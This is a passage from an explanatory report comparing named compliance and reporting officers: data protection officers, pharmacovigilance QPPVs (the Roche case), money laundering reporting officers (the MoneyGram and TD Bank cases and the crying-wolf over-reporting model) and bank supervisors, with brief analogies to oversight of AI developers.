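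The GDPR protects a DPO who speaks up in the course of the job, though the protection is weaker where an employer can plausibly cite other reasons for a dismissal. An outside DPO also has to worry about whether the client will renew the contract. The GDPR imposes no fine on a DPO who stays silent, so a DPO risks less by staying silent than an employee who has a personal legal duty to report.

The recipient can usually understand the report and act on it, because it is the same specialist authority that deals with representatives, and the DPO can explain the company's systems, which an outside representative often cannot. The authority still has to decide which of many brief, early notices deserve a closer look, and it has little information to work with if the DPO has not been told everything either.

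## The person responsible for drug safety reporting

Every company that sells medicines in the EU must name one person, the qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV), to run its system for detecting and reporting side effects. *Pharmacovigilance* is the work of finding, assessing and preventing harm from medicines. Much of it happens after a medicine goes on sale, because clinical trials usually involve too few patients to reveal rare side effects. Like a data protection officer, the QPPV oversees a system inside the company and is a contact for the authorities. But drug companies must report much more without being asked, and inspectors check whether they do.

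### The appointment

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) puts the legal duties on the company that holds the permission to sell a medicine. Under Article 104, that company must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The QPPV must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the safety system. The company must give the QPPV's name and contact details to the national authority and to the European Medicines Agency, which coordinates medicines regulation across the EU. Officials may have to search a privacy notice to find a GDPR representative, but they don't have to do this for a QPPV.

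Under the 2010 reform of the directive, reproduced by EUmonitor, a company applying for permission to sell a medicine must prove that it has a QPPV and state where that person lives and works. A national authority can also ask for a local contact, who reports to the QPPV.

Implementing Regulation 520/2012 requires the company to give the QPPV enough authority to influence its safety work and quality controls. A QPPV who is not medically trained must have help from someone who is. The EU's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices adds that authorities must be able to reach the QPPV 24 hours a day and that a deputy must cover absences. The QPPV should know the safety profile of every product and ensure that the company submits correct and complete data. The guidance also expects the QPPV to give authorities any other information relevant to a medicine's benefits and risks. Neither a GDPR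 representative nor a DPO has a comparable task.

The QPPV can be an employee or an outside contractor, and can serve more than one company if they can do the whole job for each. In a large company, the QPPV cannot read every report. Teams in several countries, often including contractors, collect and assess the reports, and the QPPV depends on these teams to recognise a side effect when they hear of one.

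### The master file

The company must describe this arrangement in a *pharmacovigilance system master file*. The file covers the QPPV, the sites where staff collect and assess reports, the computer systems, the contractors and audit results. The company must keep it in the EU, either where it does its main safety work or where the QPPV works. An authority can ask for a copy at any time, and the company has seven days to send it.

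Unlike the GDPR's record of processing, the master file must include a note of the main findings when an audit finds problems. The company must also prepare a plan to correct the problems, and it may remove the note once it has fully carried out the plan.

Since 12 February 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) has required companies to document only "major or critical" departures from their safety procedures, and only until they resolve them. The European Commission wanted to spare companies and authorities unnecessary paperwork. A shorter file should make serious problems easier to spot, but the company decides which departures are serious, so an inspector can't rely on the file alone.

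The same regulation tightened the rules on contractors. A contract for safety work must now set out how the two firms exchange safety data, and the contractor must agree to audits by the company and inspections by the authorities. Authorities can inspect the contractor even if the contract doesn't mention inspections.

### From a doctor's suspicion to a regulator's decision

Suppose a doctor in Lyon tells a drug company's sales representative that a patient taking the company's new blood pressure medicine is in hospital with liver failure. A report is valid if it has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected reaction and the medicine concerned. The doctor does not have to prove that the medicine caused the liver failure.

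The deadline runs from the day anyone working for the company, including a contractor, receives those four elements. If the representative forgets to pass the message on for a week, the company has a week less to report. Ireland's regulator took a similar approach in the Twitter case, when it rejected the idea that the deadline ran only from when the news reached the right office.

Safety staff enter the case in the company's database, code the reaction using a standard medical dictionary and ask the doctor for details such as test results and other medicines. They also decide whether the reaction is serious, meaning that it causes death, threatens life, puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay there, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Under Article 107 of the directive, the company has 15 days to report a serious suspected reaction, wherever in the world it happened, and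 90 days to report a non-serious one that happened in the EU.

The patient in Lyon is in hospital, so the 15-day deadline applies. The company sends the report to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency. The doctor could also report directly to the French authority, which would send the case to the same database.

One report proves little, since the patient might have caught hepatitis. Regulators and companies therefore look for patterns. A common screening measure is the *reporting odds ratio*:

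ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d)

Here *a* is the number of reports about the medicine that mention the reaction, *b* is the number that do not, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other medicines. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports about the new medicine mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of a million reports about all other medicines. The ratio is (20 / 980) ÷ (1,000 / 999,000), or about 20. Liver failure might be reported so much more often for this medicine because it damages livers, because its patients were already ill, or because a news story prompted doctors to report.

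A pattern that deserves investigation is called a *signal*. Assessors first read the underlying cases to see whether they support it. If a national authority or the Agency thinks a signal it has checked needs further analysis, regulators have up to 30 days to confirm it. The Agency's safety committee can then ask the company to review all relevant cases. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466*, the company should include relevant EudraVigilance data in its answer, not just the cases in its own files.

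The committee may recommend no action, a new study, a warning in the patient leaflet or a letter to doctors. If the danger is serious enough, it can recommend taking the medicine off the market. The European Commission makes the binding decision for medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, and national authorities usually make it for the rest.

Some safety issues are too urgent for this process. The EU guidance defines an *emerging safety issue* as one that a company believes needs a regulator's urgent attention because it could greatly affect patients or the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks. An alarming study result could qualify even if no doctor had reported a side effect. The company must notify the authorities in writing as soon as possible, and no later than three working days after establishing that the issue meets the definition.

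This deadline is shorter than the 15-day deadline for individual cases but easier to delay. It starts when the company reaches a conclusion, so managers who dislike the likely conclusion can postpone it by asking for more analysis. The 15-day deadline leaves less room for this because it starts when someone receives a report, before anyone has decided how much it matters.

### What inspectors find

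Inspectors check that drug companies' safety systems work as the master file describes. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) describes the procedure in *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*. One to four inspectors spend two to five days on an inspection, on site or remotely. They expect the QPPV or a delegate to be available throughout, but they also interview the staff who do the work and can search the company's safety database. They can therefore compare the QPPV's account with the staff's, which makes it harder for the QPPV to act as a buffer.

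Regulators announce most inspections in advance, but a tip from a whistleblower or another regulator can trigger one with little or no notice. Inspectors grade each problem as *critical*, *major* or *minor*. A problem is critical if it harms patients, may endanger public health or seriously breaks the law. It is major if it could harm patients or breaks the rules less seriously.

The European Medicines Agency publishes figures for companies whose medicines have an EU-wide authorisation. The table combines three editions of its *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group*, covering 2021 and 2022 (published in 2023), 2023 (published in 2024) and 2024 (published in 2025). All figures are for human medicines, and the findings come only from inspections that the Agency's medicines committee requested.

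| Year | All inspections in the programme | Requested by the committee | Critical findings | Major findings | Minor findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 52 | 10 | 0 | 43 | 37 |
| 2022 | 63 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| 2023 | 36 | 9 | 1 | 32 | 61 |
| 2024 | 59 | 10 | 0 | 29 | 58 |

The 34 inspections that produced one critical finding are a small part of the total. More than 90 percent of EU inspections take place under national programmes, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Inspections and compliance*. The agency's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors Working Group for 2018* (2020) counted 255 inspections for human medicines across the EU and its close partners that year. It also gave findings for a wider group of inspections than the later reports do, including some under national programmes, and these produced 18 critical and 157 major findings. The later figures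 may therefore make companies look better than they are.

British figures show more serious problems. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report April 2021* (2023) recorded 32 inspections in the year to March 2022, with 6 critical, 72 major and 91 minor findings. Every inspection produced at least two findings. Earlier critical findings or new intelligence had triggered 14 of the 32 inspections, so the sample leaned towards companies already under suspicion. These are the latest figures in the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present*.

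It is hard to say how many findings concern the QPPV's oversight, because the categories keep changing:

- In 2013–14 the MHRA reported one critical finding on the QPPV's roles and responsibilities. The total that year was 19, according to the trade article *MHRA Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report Published*.
- In 2014–15 there were 27 critical findings, and MHRA (2015) put 11 percent of them, or about three, under oversight by the company.
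- In 2015–16 the MHRA reported 11 critical findings. About three concerned supervision of the safety system, a category that included the QPPV's oversight along with errors in the master file and in information given to authorities.
- In 2021–22 the regulator counted the QPPV's role within quality management, which had 42 of the 169 findings of all grades. It gave no separate figure for the QPPV.

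The EU reports are also inconclusive. In 2018, inspectors made no critical or major findings about local qualified persons for pharmacovigilance (QPPVs), who are the national contacts. In 2024, the QPPV was among the three most common problem areas for veterinary medicines but not for human medicines.

A low count would not prove that QPPVs supervise well. If a company sends reports late because its QPPV never checked on a contractor, an inspector may record only the late reporting. The individual cases are more informative. One company in the 2021–22 figures had already received a major finding, despite having a QPPV, for failing to submit periodic safety reports on two active substances. When inspectors returned, it had failed to submit them for four.

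In another case, inspectors compared patients' medical records with the data from a company's safety study and found serious adverse events that nobody had entered in the study database. The company had made no monitoring visits to the clinics between the start and end of the study. The QPPV could not have found these events by checking the database.

Formal punishment is rare in the UK. A critical finding usually leads to another inspection within 12 to 18 months, and the regulator's page on good practice lists only one infringement notice, issued to Omega Pharma in October 2013.

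### The Roche case

The best-known failure of this system came to light during a routine British inspection of the Swiss drug maker Roche in January and February 2012, according to Chemistry World. During the inspection, Roche identified about 80,000 reports that it had never assessed for side effects it should report in the EU, including 15,161 reports of deaths. Some of the unassessed reports dated back to 1997, according to Drug Discovery News' *EMA acts on alleged deficiencies in Roche's reporting of medicines safety*.

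The reports came from a patient support programme in the United States that helped people with insurance and payment for their medicines. They concerned medicines from Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary, and had never entered the company's global safety database, according to Wise (2012) in *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*.

The number of deaths was alarming but hard to interpret. The programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, because it had to manage insurance payments and stop shipments. Some of the medicines treated cancer, and many of the patients taking them might have died of the disease. The European Medicines Agency did not know how many deaths, if any, were linked to a medicine, or whether doctors had already reported some of the cases. Someone at Roche should have examined the reports to find out.

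The inspectors found other failures in how Roche assessed and reported suspected side effects, involving about 23,000 cases from its reporting systems and 600 from clinical trials. A Roche spokesman later said that the figure of 80,000 had fallen to around 23,000, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. It is unclear how the spokesman's figure relates to the Agency's separate figure of 23,000.

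In June 2012 the Agency told Roche to report all known reportable cases immediately and to assess every report from the American programme. Roche had until 27 June to submit a revised plan. In October, at the European Commission's request, the Agency opened an infringement procedure covering 19 medicines with EU-wide authorisations. It was the first case under the EU's Penalties Regulation, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017). The regulation allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual EU turnover.

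British inspectors returned in October and November 2013 and this time also visited Genentech in the United States. Roche brought a claim in the High Court in London over the re-inspection. The National Archives has published the judgment.

Meanwhile the European Medicines Agency's safety committee examined whether the missing data changed the balance of benefits and risks of Roche's medicines. The Agency announced that it had found no important new safety concerns and had no new advice for patients.

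The infringement procedure took much longer. According to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, the Agency sent its findings to the Commission in April 2014, and the Commission returned the file for further inquiry in July 2015. The Agency submitted its final report in July 2016. The Commission closed the case on 15 December 2017, more than five years after the procedure began. A headline in the European Commission's *Pharma investigations* (2017) says it did so "without penalty". The Commission was satisfied with the improvements Roche had made. Roche said it had accepted all the inspection findings.

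### Why a named person did not prevent it

Companies already needed a QPPV in 2012. The rules at the time made the QPPV responsible for a system that collected all suspected side effects reported to the company's staff and made them accessible at one point in the EU. The EU also required companies to keep detailed records of suspected reactions in other countries, so Roche was not excused just because the reports came from the United States.

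The European Medicines Agency's public statements on the case do not mention Roche's QPPV, and its *Infringement procedure against Roche* explains that information in the procedure is confidential. The QPPV may not have known about the reports, or may have known and been unable to get anyone to assess them. The public statements do not show which of these two failures occurred.

The programme's design makes ignorance plausible. Its staff arranged payments and deliveries, so they may have treated a death as a reason to stop a shipment rather than as possible evidence about a medicine. Nobody put the reports in the global safety database, so a QPPV in Europe could have reviewed every case in it without seeing them. To find them, the QPPV would have had to ask which parts of the company heard from patients, including parts with no safety duties.

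Roche could identify the reports once inspectors were examining its system. The inspection therefore brought out information that Roche had a duty to report unasked but hadn't. The QPPV may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many other problems QPPVs catch before an inspector arrives. But a named person depends on the system they supervise for information, and somebody else has to check whether that system covers the whole company.

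Inspectors now look for this weakness. The EU's categories for 2018 and the UK's for 2021–22 both include safety data from patient support programmes. The 2025 rules on contractors also help, since a company may pay another firm to run such a programme. But those rules apply to contracts for safety work, and a company might not think of an insurance helpline as safety work.

It may have been reasonable not to fine Roche, since the review found no new dangers and the company corrected its system. Roche also suffered bad publicity and years of investigation. But a company cannot know in advance whether unread reports will reveal a danger, and a penalty that depends on finding harm does little to discourage companies from leaving reports unread.

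### The US agent

The United States has a much weaker version of the role. A foreign factory that makes medicines for the American market must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and name a *US agent*. Federal rules require the agent to live or have a place of business in the country and to be physically present there, so a mailbox or answering service does not qualify.

The agent passes on and responds to the FDA's messages, answers questions about imported medicines and helps to schedule inspections. If the FDA cannot reach the factory quickly, it can send documents to the agent instead, which counts as delivering them to the factory.

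The agent's role is closer to a GDPR representative's than to a QPPV's. The agent does not run a safety system or keep a master file, and needs no authority over the factory. An agent who heard that a medicine was causing liver failure would have no duty as agent to tell the FDA.

In the United States, a company with an approved medicine must generally report to the FDA, within 15 calendar days, any reaction that is both serious and unexpected, so the FDA does not depend on the agent to learn of side effects. The company is not required to appoint anyone like a QPPV. Comparing late or missing reports in the two systems might show how much the named person helps, but the result would be hard to interpret because the rules and inspections also differ in other ways.

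### The four questions for a QPPV

A QPPV usually learns of a risk if the report enters the company's safety system. The law requires the company to build that system and gives the QPPV authority over it, so the QPPV depends less than a DPO does on colleagues remembering to call. The main gap, as the Roche case showed, is reports that staff never recognise as safety information.

The duty to report without being asked is much stronger in drug safety than in data protection. A company must report a serious suspected reaction without first establishing that the medicine caused it or that many patients are at risk. The directive also requires companies and authorities to inform each other of new or changed risks. These duties fall on the company, but the QPPV is responsible for the system used to fulfil them. Under the guidance, the QPPV should also pass on other relevant information.

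The personal consequences are less clear. The directive requires member states to penalise companies that break the safety rules, but leaves any personal penalties for the QPPV to national law. Its article on the QPPV also lacks the GDPR's ban on dismissing a DPO for doing the job. A company that replaces its QPPV must give the authorities the new name, but the article does not require it to explain why the previous one left. An outside QPPV, like an outside representative, could lose a client by being difficult.

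Regulators can compare a report from Lyon with reports about the same medicine from other countries because the reports follow a standard format. A report that looks trivial to the company can therefore be useful, since the regulator may already have nineteen others like it. Regulators can also ask the company for more data and send inspectors to check the answer, and a specialist committee can recommend action.

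## The officer who reports suspected money laundering

Drug companies must report side effects without being asked, but that duty falls on the company. For money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income, British law makes one person in each bank responsible for reporting suspicions. This *money laundering reporting officer* (MLRO) can go to prison for failing to do so. The suspicions are mostly about the bank's customers, while the other roles deal with hazards that the company itself has created, so a bank usually has less to lose from a report than a drug company does.

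### From a cashier's suspicion to a report

The UK's main law on money laundering is the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. It imposes reporting duties on a "regulated sector", which includes banks and other businesses that criminals might use to move money, such as estate agents and accountants.

Suppose a cashier at a bank in Leeds suspects money laundering because a café with few customers pays in £9,000 in cash every Friday. The cashier must disclose the suspicion, normally to the MLRO, whom the Act calls the *nominated officer*. That fulfils the cashier's legal duty, and the MLRO then decides whether to report the suspicion to the authorities.

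The MLRO looks at the account's history and at what the bank knows about the owner, and can close the matter if, for example, the owner also runs a busy market stall. If the suspicion remains, the MLRO sends a *suspicious activity report* to the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, the part of the National Crime Agency that receives and analyses these reports. The MLRO does not need proof to send one. According to the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, the report is not a crime report, so a bank that has been robbed must still call the police.

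If the café owner now asks the bank to send £40,000 abroad, the bank could itself be laundering money by making the payment despite its suspicion. The MLRO can ask the agency for a *defence against money laundering*, which protects the bank if it goes ahead. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it doesn't, the bank may make the payment. A refusal starts a further waiting period, which gives investigators time to seek a court order over the money.

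Section 331 of the Act creates an offence specifically for the nominated officer. It applies when a colleague's disclosure gives the officer knowledge or suspicion of money laundering, or "reasonable grounds" for either, and the officer does not report it as soon as practicable. An MLRO who noticed nothing can therefore be guilty if the signs were plain enough. Prosecutors must also show that the officer could have helped investigators. According to the Gambling Commission, which regulates British casinos, this means that the officer knew who the launderer was or where the money was, or believed that the information might help to identify either. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

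A manager who wants to keep a profitable customer can argue that the suspicion is weak, but cannot take over the MLRO's criminal liability. The MLRO can respond to pressure to stay quiet by pointing out that doing so might be a crime.

### Secrecy and legal protection

Once the report has gone in, it is a separate offence for anyone at the bank to *tip off* the café owner by revealing it in a way that could harm an investigation. The ban stops suspects from moving their money before the police arrive. It also gives the MLRO some protection, since the customer usually never finds out who made the report. But it can be awkward for staff, who may have to delay a payment without giving the real reason.

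American banks face a similar ban. In September 2026 US regulators told them they may discuss possible fraud with a customer who is the subject of a report, as long as they don't reveal that the report exists, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. That should help when the customer is the victim, such as a pensioner sending savings to a scammer.

British law also protects people who report. A report that meets the Act's conditions does not breach the bank's duty of confidentiality to its customer. If the bank asks for a defence in good faith and the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the customer cannot sue the bank over the request. These rules protect the bank and its staff against customers, but they do less to protect an MLRO from an employer who is unhappy about losing business.

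### The American and European versions

The US equivalent is the Bank Secrecy Act officer, whom every bank must appoint to run its anti-money-laundering programme. Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. American law places the duty to report mainly on the bank, and has no close equivalent of the British offence that applies to one named officer. It still allows penalties against individuals who break the rules, and it protects banks and their staff from lawsuits over their reports.

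An EU regulation adopted in 2024 will replace much of the current mix of national rules from July 2027. Banks and other covered businesses will need a compliance officer who is responsible for reporting suspicions to the national financial intelligence unit. If a business removes this officer, it must tell its supervisor whether the removal was related to the officer's work, and the officer may give the supervisor their own account. The GDPR has no equivalent provision for a departing data protection officer. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority has also consulted on common standards for the reports, according to AMLP Forum's *NCA issues latest edition of the SARs Reporter Booklet*.

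### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram

The best-known American penalty against an individual was Thomas Haider's. He had been chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, whose customers sent money through thousands of local outlets. Swindlers used some of those outlets to collect payments from their victims. FinCEN first set Haider's penalty at $1 million in December 2014, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*.

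Haider's lawyers argued that the Bank Secrecy Act did not allow the government to hold individuals responsible for a company's failures. Judge David Doty disagreed, pointing to wording in the Act that allows penalties against people such as partners and directors (Thomson Reuters, *MoneyGram CCO temporary employment bar*). Haider settled in May 2017, agreeing to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money transmitters for three years (FinCEN, 2017).

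Haider admitted that he had let outlets stay open despite evidence of fraud and had no proper policy for closing the riskiest ones. He also admitted to a programme that kept MoneyGram's fraud reports from the analysts whose job was to file suspicious activity reports, according to Mondaq's *CCO of money transfer company settles case involving AML compliance failures*.

Roche had a similar problem when its patient support programme recorded deaths that never entered the drug safety database, but at MoneyGram the US government held a named person responsible for the gap. This is a useful precedent for getting reporting officers to look beyond the reports sent to them. An officer who is liable only for the suspicions that reach them has some reason to let fewer arrive. Making them liable for the reporting system gives them a reason to find out where complaints go.

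The case is weaker evidence that such penalties change behaviour. The final sum was a quarter of the original and came more than two years after FinCEN first imposed the penalty. Compliance officers elsewhere may have learned to build better systems, or to avoid jobs at risky companies. The liability of other senior managers in banks raises the same problem.

### TD Bank

TD Bank had officers in charge of its anti-money-laundering programme and still failed on a much larger scale. In October 2024 the Canadian group's American bank pleaded guilty to federal charges, and the group agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's automated monitoring had left out $18.3 trillion of customer activity between January 2018 and April 2024, about 92 percent of the total. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

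Most suspicions in a large bank begin with software that flags unusual transactions. If the software never examines a transaction, the reporting officer will probably never hear about it. In one case, the Justice Department blamed a policy of keeping costs flat while the bank and its risks grew. An officer who is willing to report can still have little to report, because somebody else controls the monitoring budget.

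Suspicious activity reports are also not designed to reveal a failure like TD's. They describe what customers may be doing. If a bank has stopped monitoring most of its transactions, that matters far more than any one report, but it doesn't belong on the form. Section 331 of the British Act has the same limit, since it concerns suspicions that "another person" is laundering money. An MLRO can comply with it fully while the bank's monitoring system is failing, and a supervisor has to learn about that failure in some other way, such as an inspection.

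### How many reports there are, and who uses them

The UK Financial Intelligence Unit received 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, or about 3,400 every working day. Banks sent around 85 percent of them, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The total was slightly lower than the year before. It was also below the 2021–22 total of 901,255, a record at the time, according to WiredGov's *Suspicious Activity Report (SARs) Annual Report 2022* (2023).

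Other professions send very few reports. Accountants filed just over 6,000 through the National Crime Agency's online portal in 2024–25, according to its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Paley, in *SAR struck*, calls the overall volume "unwieldily high" but some sectors "glaringly underrepresented", including the professionals who help criminals to hide money.

Staff at the Financial Intelligence Unit analyse the reports and send the most sensitive ones to the organisations that should investigate them. They make nearly all the rest available to police and other agencies through a secure database, which holds more than 4.5 million reports. Investigators therefore see many of the reports only when they search the database for a name.

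It is hard to say how many reports anyone uses. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that reports had "assisted" in keeping £230.4 million from suspected criminals in the year to March 2023, 36 percent of all the assets authorities denied them that year. This is good evidence that the database is valuable, but a report can assist a case that would have succeeded anyway, and the figure doesn't show what share of the reports contributed.

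Requests for a defence are easier to track because each one needs a decision. The 57,666 requests in 2024–25 led to 2,048 measures against assets, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, or about one for every 28 requests. These should be among the more useful reports, since the bank has identified particular money that it is about to move. The other 800,000 or so reports probably lead to action less often, though they may help in ways that no one counts. The agency credits reports with helping to trace murder suspects and find young women trafficked into the UK.

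### The "crying wolf" model

If failing to report can lead to prison or a large fine, and a mistaken report does the officer almost no harm, a cautious officer will report nearly everything. The economist Előd Takáts (2006) produced the first formal analysis of the consequences in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. The title refers to the fable of the shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore the real one.

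In the model, a bank monitors transactions and privately judges how suspicious each one is. The government sees only whether the bank has filed a report, and uses the reports to choose what to investigate. It fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering. Filing a report also costs the bank something.

A simplified version shows how the bank decides. Let *p* be the bank's estimate of the probability that a transaction is laundering, *q* the chance that the authorities will later discover laundering that the bank failed to report, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of a report. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *q* × *F*, so the bank reports when

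*p* > *c* / (*q* × *F*)

Suppose a report costs £50, the chance of discovery is 5 percent and the fine is £10,000. The bank reports any transaction it thinks is more than 10 percent likely to be laundering. If the government raises the fine to £100,000, that threshold falls to 1 percent. The bank now reports many transactions it believes are almost certainly innocent, and the form doesn't show which ones.

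In an example with invented totals, banks send 2,000 reports under the lower fine, of which 600 concern real laundering. Under the higher fine they send 20,000, of which 900 concern real laundering. The higher fine brings in 300 more real cases, so an authority that could investigate every report would be better off.

But suppose the authority has enough staff to read only 2,000 reports. With the lower fine, it reads them all and finds 600 true cases. With the higher fine, it reads one report in ten, chosen at random, and finds about 90. It would have to read more than 13,000 to find 600. At the extreme, if a bank reported every transaction, its reports would not help the authority decide which ones to investigate.

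A personal duty to report can make over-reporting worse. When an MLRO makes a needless report, the bank pays for the staff time and loses the customer, but the MLRO might go to prison for failing to make a required one. An MLRO acting only out of self-interest would therefore report at an even lower level of suspicion than the bank would choose. Legal protection for good-faith reports also encourages MLROs to report on weaker suspicion. The same duty and protection make the role a good channel for a single serious suspicion.

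Low fines would not work either, because a bank that pays little or nothing for missing suspicious transactions has little reason to spend money looking for them. The problem in the model is an *excessive* fine, and nobody knows exactly at what level a fine becomes excessive.

### Does the model fit the evidence?

Takáts considered the available evidence consistent with the model, but later research from Italy gives some reason for doubt. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's financial intelligence unit to compare changes in reporting at banks that had on-site inspections with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities then intervened. The increase was not confined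 to low-quality reports, although the crying wolf theory suggests it might be.

This result is important, but it doesn't refute the model. A larger fine only frightens a bank, while an inspector can also show the bank that it has overlooked a whole type of transaction. The Italian study therefore supports inspections more clearly than it supports higher penalties. Italian researchers also still take over-reporting seriously, and dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) call it "a crucial shortcoming" that any anti-money-laundering system should try to fix.

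The model also assumes that the authority uses each report to decide whether to open an investigation. But police often already have a suspect and search the database for the name, so a report that looked trivial when it was filed may be valuable months later. Weak reports of side effects help medicines regulators in a similar way. When police use the database like this, the 300 extra true reports in the example are useful and the 19,100 false ones mostly go unread, though each false report may still contain private financial details about an innocent person.

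### Ways to reduce the flood

Software might rank the reports so that officials don't have to read them at random. In the worked example, it would need to put more than 600 of the 900 true cases into the top 2,000 reports, a tenth of the total, to beat the result with the lower fine. That may well be possible if each report explains why the bank was suspicious and the software can compare it with others about the same person. It is much harder if MLROs have filled in thousands of forms with the same defensive wording.

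The UK is trying a version of this. The National Crime Agency's Data Fusion project combines law enforcement and industry data to identify economic crime worth pursuing. It moved from a pilot to normal operation in 2025–26, according to the agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026*. In its *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, the agency's National Economic Crime Centre credits the project with more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence for law enforcement in a year. The Centre also wants "more focused SAR reporting" and a system built around threats more than compliance, which comes close to admitting that too many reports exist to protect the sender.

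Charging a fee for each report would directly reduce the bank's incentive to send reports it doesn't believe in. In the simplified model, adding a £450 fee to the £50 cost of a report would restore the 10 percent threshold even with a fine of £100,000, and the bank would still have a strong reason to look for laundering. But a fee would also discourage estate agents and accountants, who already report little. The UK's Economic Crime Levy, which helps pay for the agency's new projects, is based on a firm's revenue, so it raises money without charging for each report.

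Lawmakers can also stop requiring reports that they know are of little use. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2023) let regulated firms make some small transfers, such as returning a customer's money when an account closes, without first seeking a defence. Requests for a defence still rose by 1 percent in 2024–25, so the change probably deals with only a small part of the problem.

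Feedback might do more, but MLROs get surprisingly little. The agency acknowledges each report but doesn't routinely tell the sender what happened to it, because that could endanger an investigation. An MLRO may therefore file hundreds of reports without finding out which suspicions were right. The UK Financial Intelligence Unit's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2026) offers anonymised examples of how police have used reports. These help with morale and show what a useful report looks like, but an MLRO can't learn from success stories which reports to stop sending. Even a yearly figure for each bank, showing how many of its reports an investigator had opened, would be more informative and should reveal little about any investigation.

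### The four questions for an MLRO

An MLRO is well placed to learn of suspicions, because colleagues also commit an offence if they keep a suspicion to themselves. Colleagues can meet their duty to report by telling the MLRO. The MLRO may still miss activity that no employee or software has noticed.

The duty to report without being asked is as strong as the law can reasonably make it, but it is narrow. It covers customers and others who may be laundering money, and leaves out most of what a supervisor would want to know about the bank itself. A similar duty for AI developers would have to cover the employer's own failures, which an employer has much more reason to hide than a customer's suspected laundering.

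A money laundering reporting officer (MLRO) risks more by staying silent than by speaking up, whereas silence is usually the safe choice for a data protection officer. Speaking up can still damage an MLRO's career, but the EU's new rule on removals at least gives the supervisor a chance to hear about an MLRO's removal.

The agency that receives these reports has the expertise to understand them and access to investigators who can act on them, but it lacks time. It is also a crime agency, not the bank's supervisor, so reports that together reveal a bank's carelessness may go to officials who are looking for criminals among its customers.

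## Bank compliance officers and resident bank supervisors

Banks report suspicions about their customers to a crime agency, but a bank's own failings are a matter for its *supervisor*, the authority that checks whether the bank is safe and obeys the rules. Large banks and their supervisors talk almost daily, and in the United States some supervisory staff work inside the bank. Supervisors have still missed dangers that people in the bank knew about, and have been slow to act on others they had found themselves.

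### How a bank answers its supervisor

A large bank's compliance staff write its policies, train employees and test samples of transactions. They report their findings to the bank's managers and board, while a liaison team usually deals with the supervisor.

Suppose an examiner asks why a trading desk has exceeded its loss limit. The liaison team passes the question to the desk's risk manager, who drafts an answer. Compliance staff check the draft, and a lawyer may remove a phrase that sounds like an admission. If the examiner wants a meeting, the team tells the bank staff attending what the examiner already knows and which questions to expect. The examiner therefore hears an agreed account and may never meet a trader who doubts it.

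*Resident supervisors* can avoid some of this. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered US banks, keeps permanent teams at the largest ones. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has dedicated teams for the groups that own them. These supervisors read reports written for the bank's own managers and regularly meet its risk and audit staff, without waiting for a formal examination. Some AI developers now allow embedded assessments, which are a similar idea.

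British supervisors mostly work from their own offices. They rely more on a legal duty that makes banks volunteer information.

### The duty to tell the regulator what it would expect to know

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms behave. Under Principle 11 of its rulebook, a firm must be open and cooperative with its regulators and must disclose "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial safety, has a nearly identical rule.

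Most reporting duties start with a defined event, such as a data breach or a serious side effect. Principle 11 instead requires the firm to consider what the regulator would want to know, so a bank can't excuse its silence by saying that no form covered the problem. Because this standard is vague, a firm may honestly misjudge what the regulator expects, and a cautious one may report too much. The rulebook reduces the uncertainty by listing some matters that firms must always report.

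The Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, enforced the duty against the insurer Prudential in 2013. In 2010 Prudential had planned to buy AIA, a large Asian insurer, in a deal that would have transformed the company, but it did not tell the authority until the news leaked to the press. The authority fined the group £30 million and publicly censured its chief executive. It did not accept Prudential's worry about leaks as an excuse for failing to tell it.

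### The Senior Managers Regime

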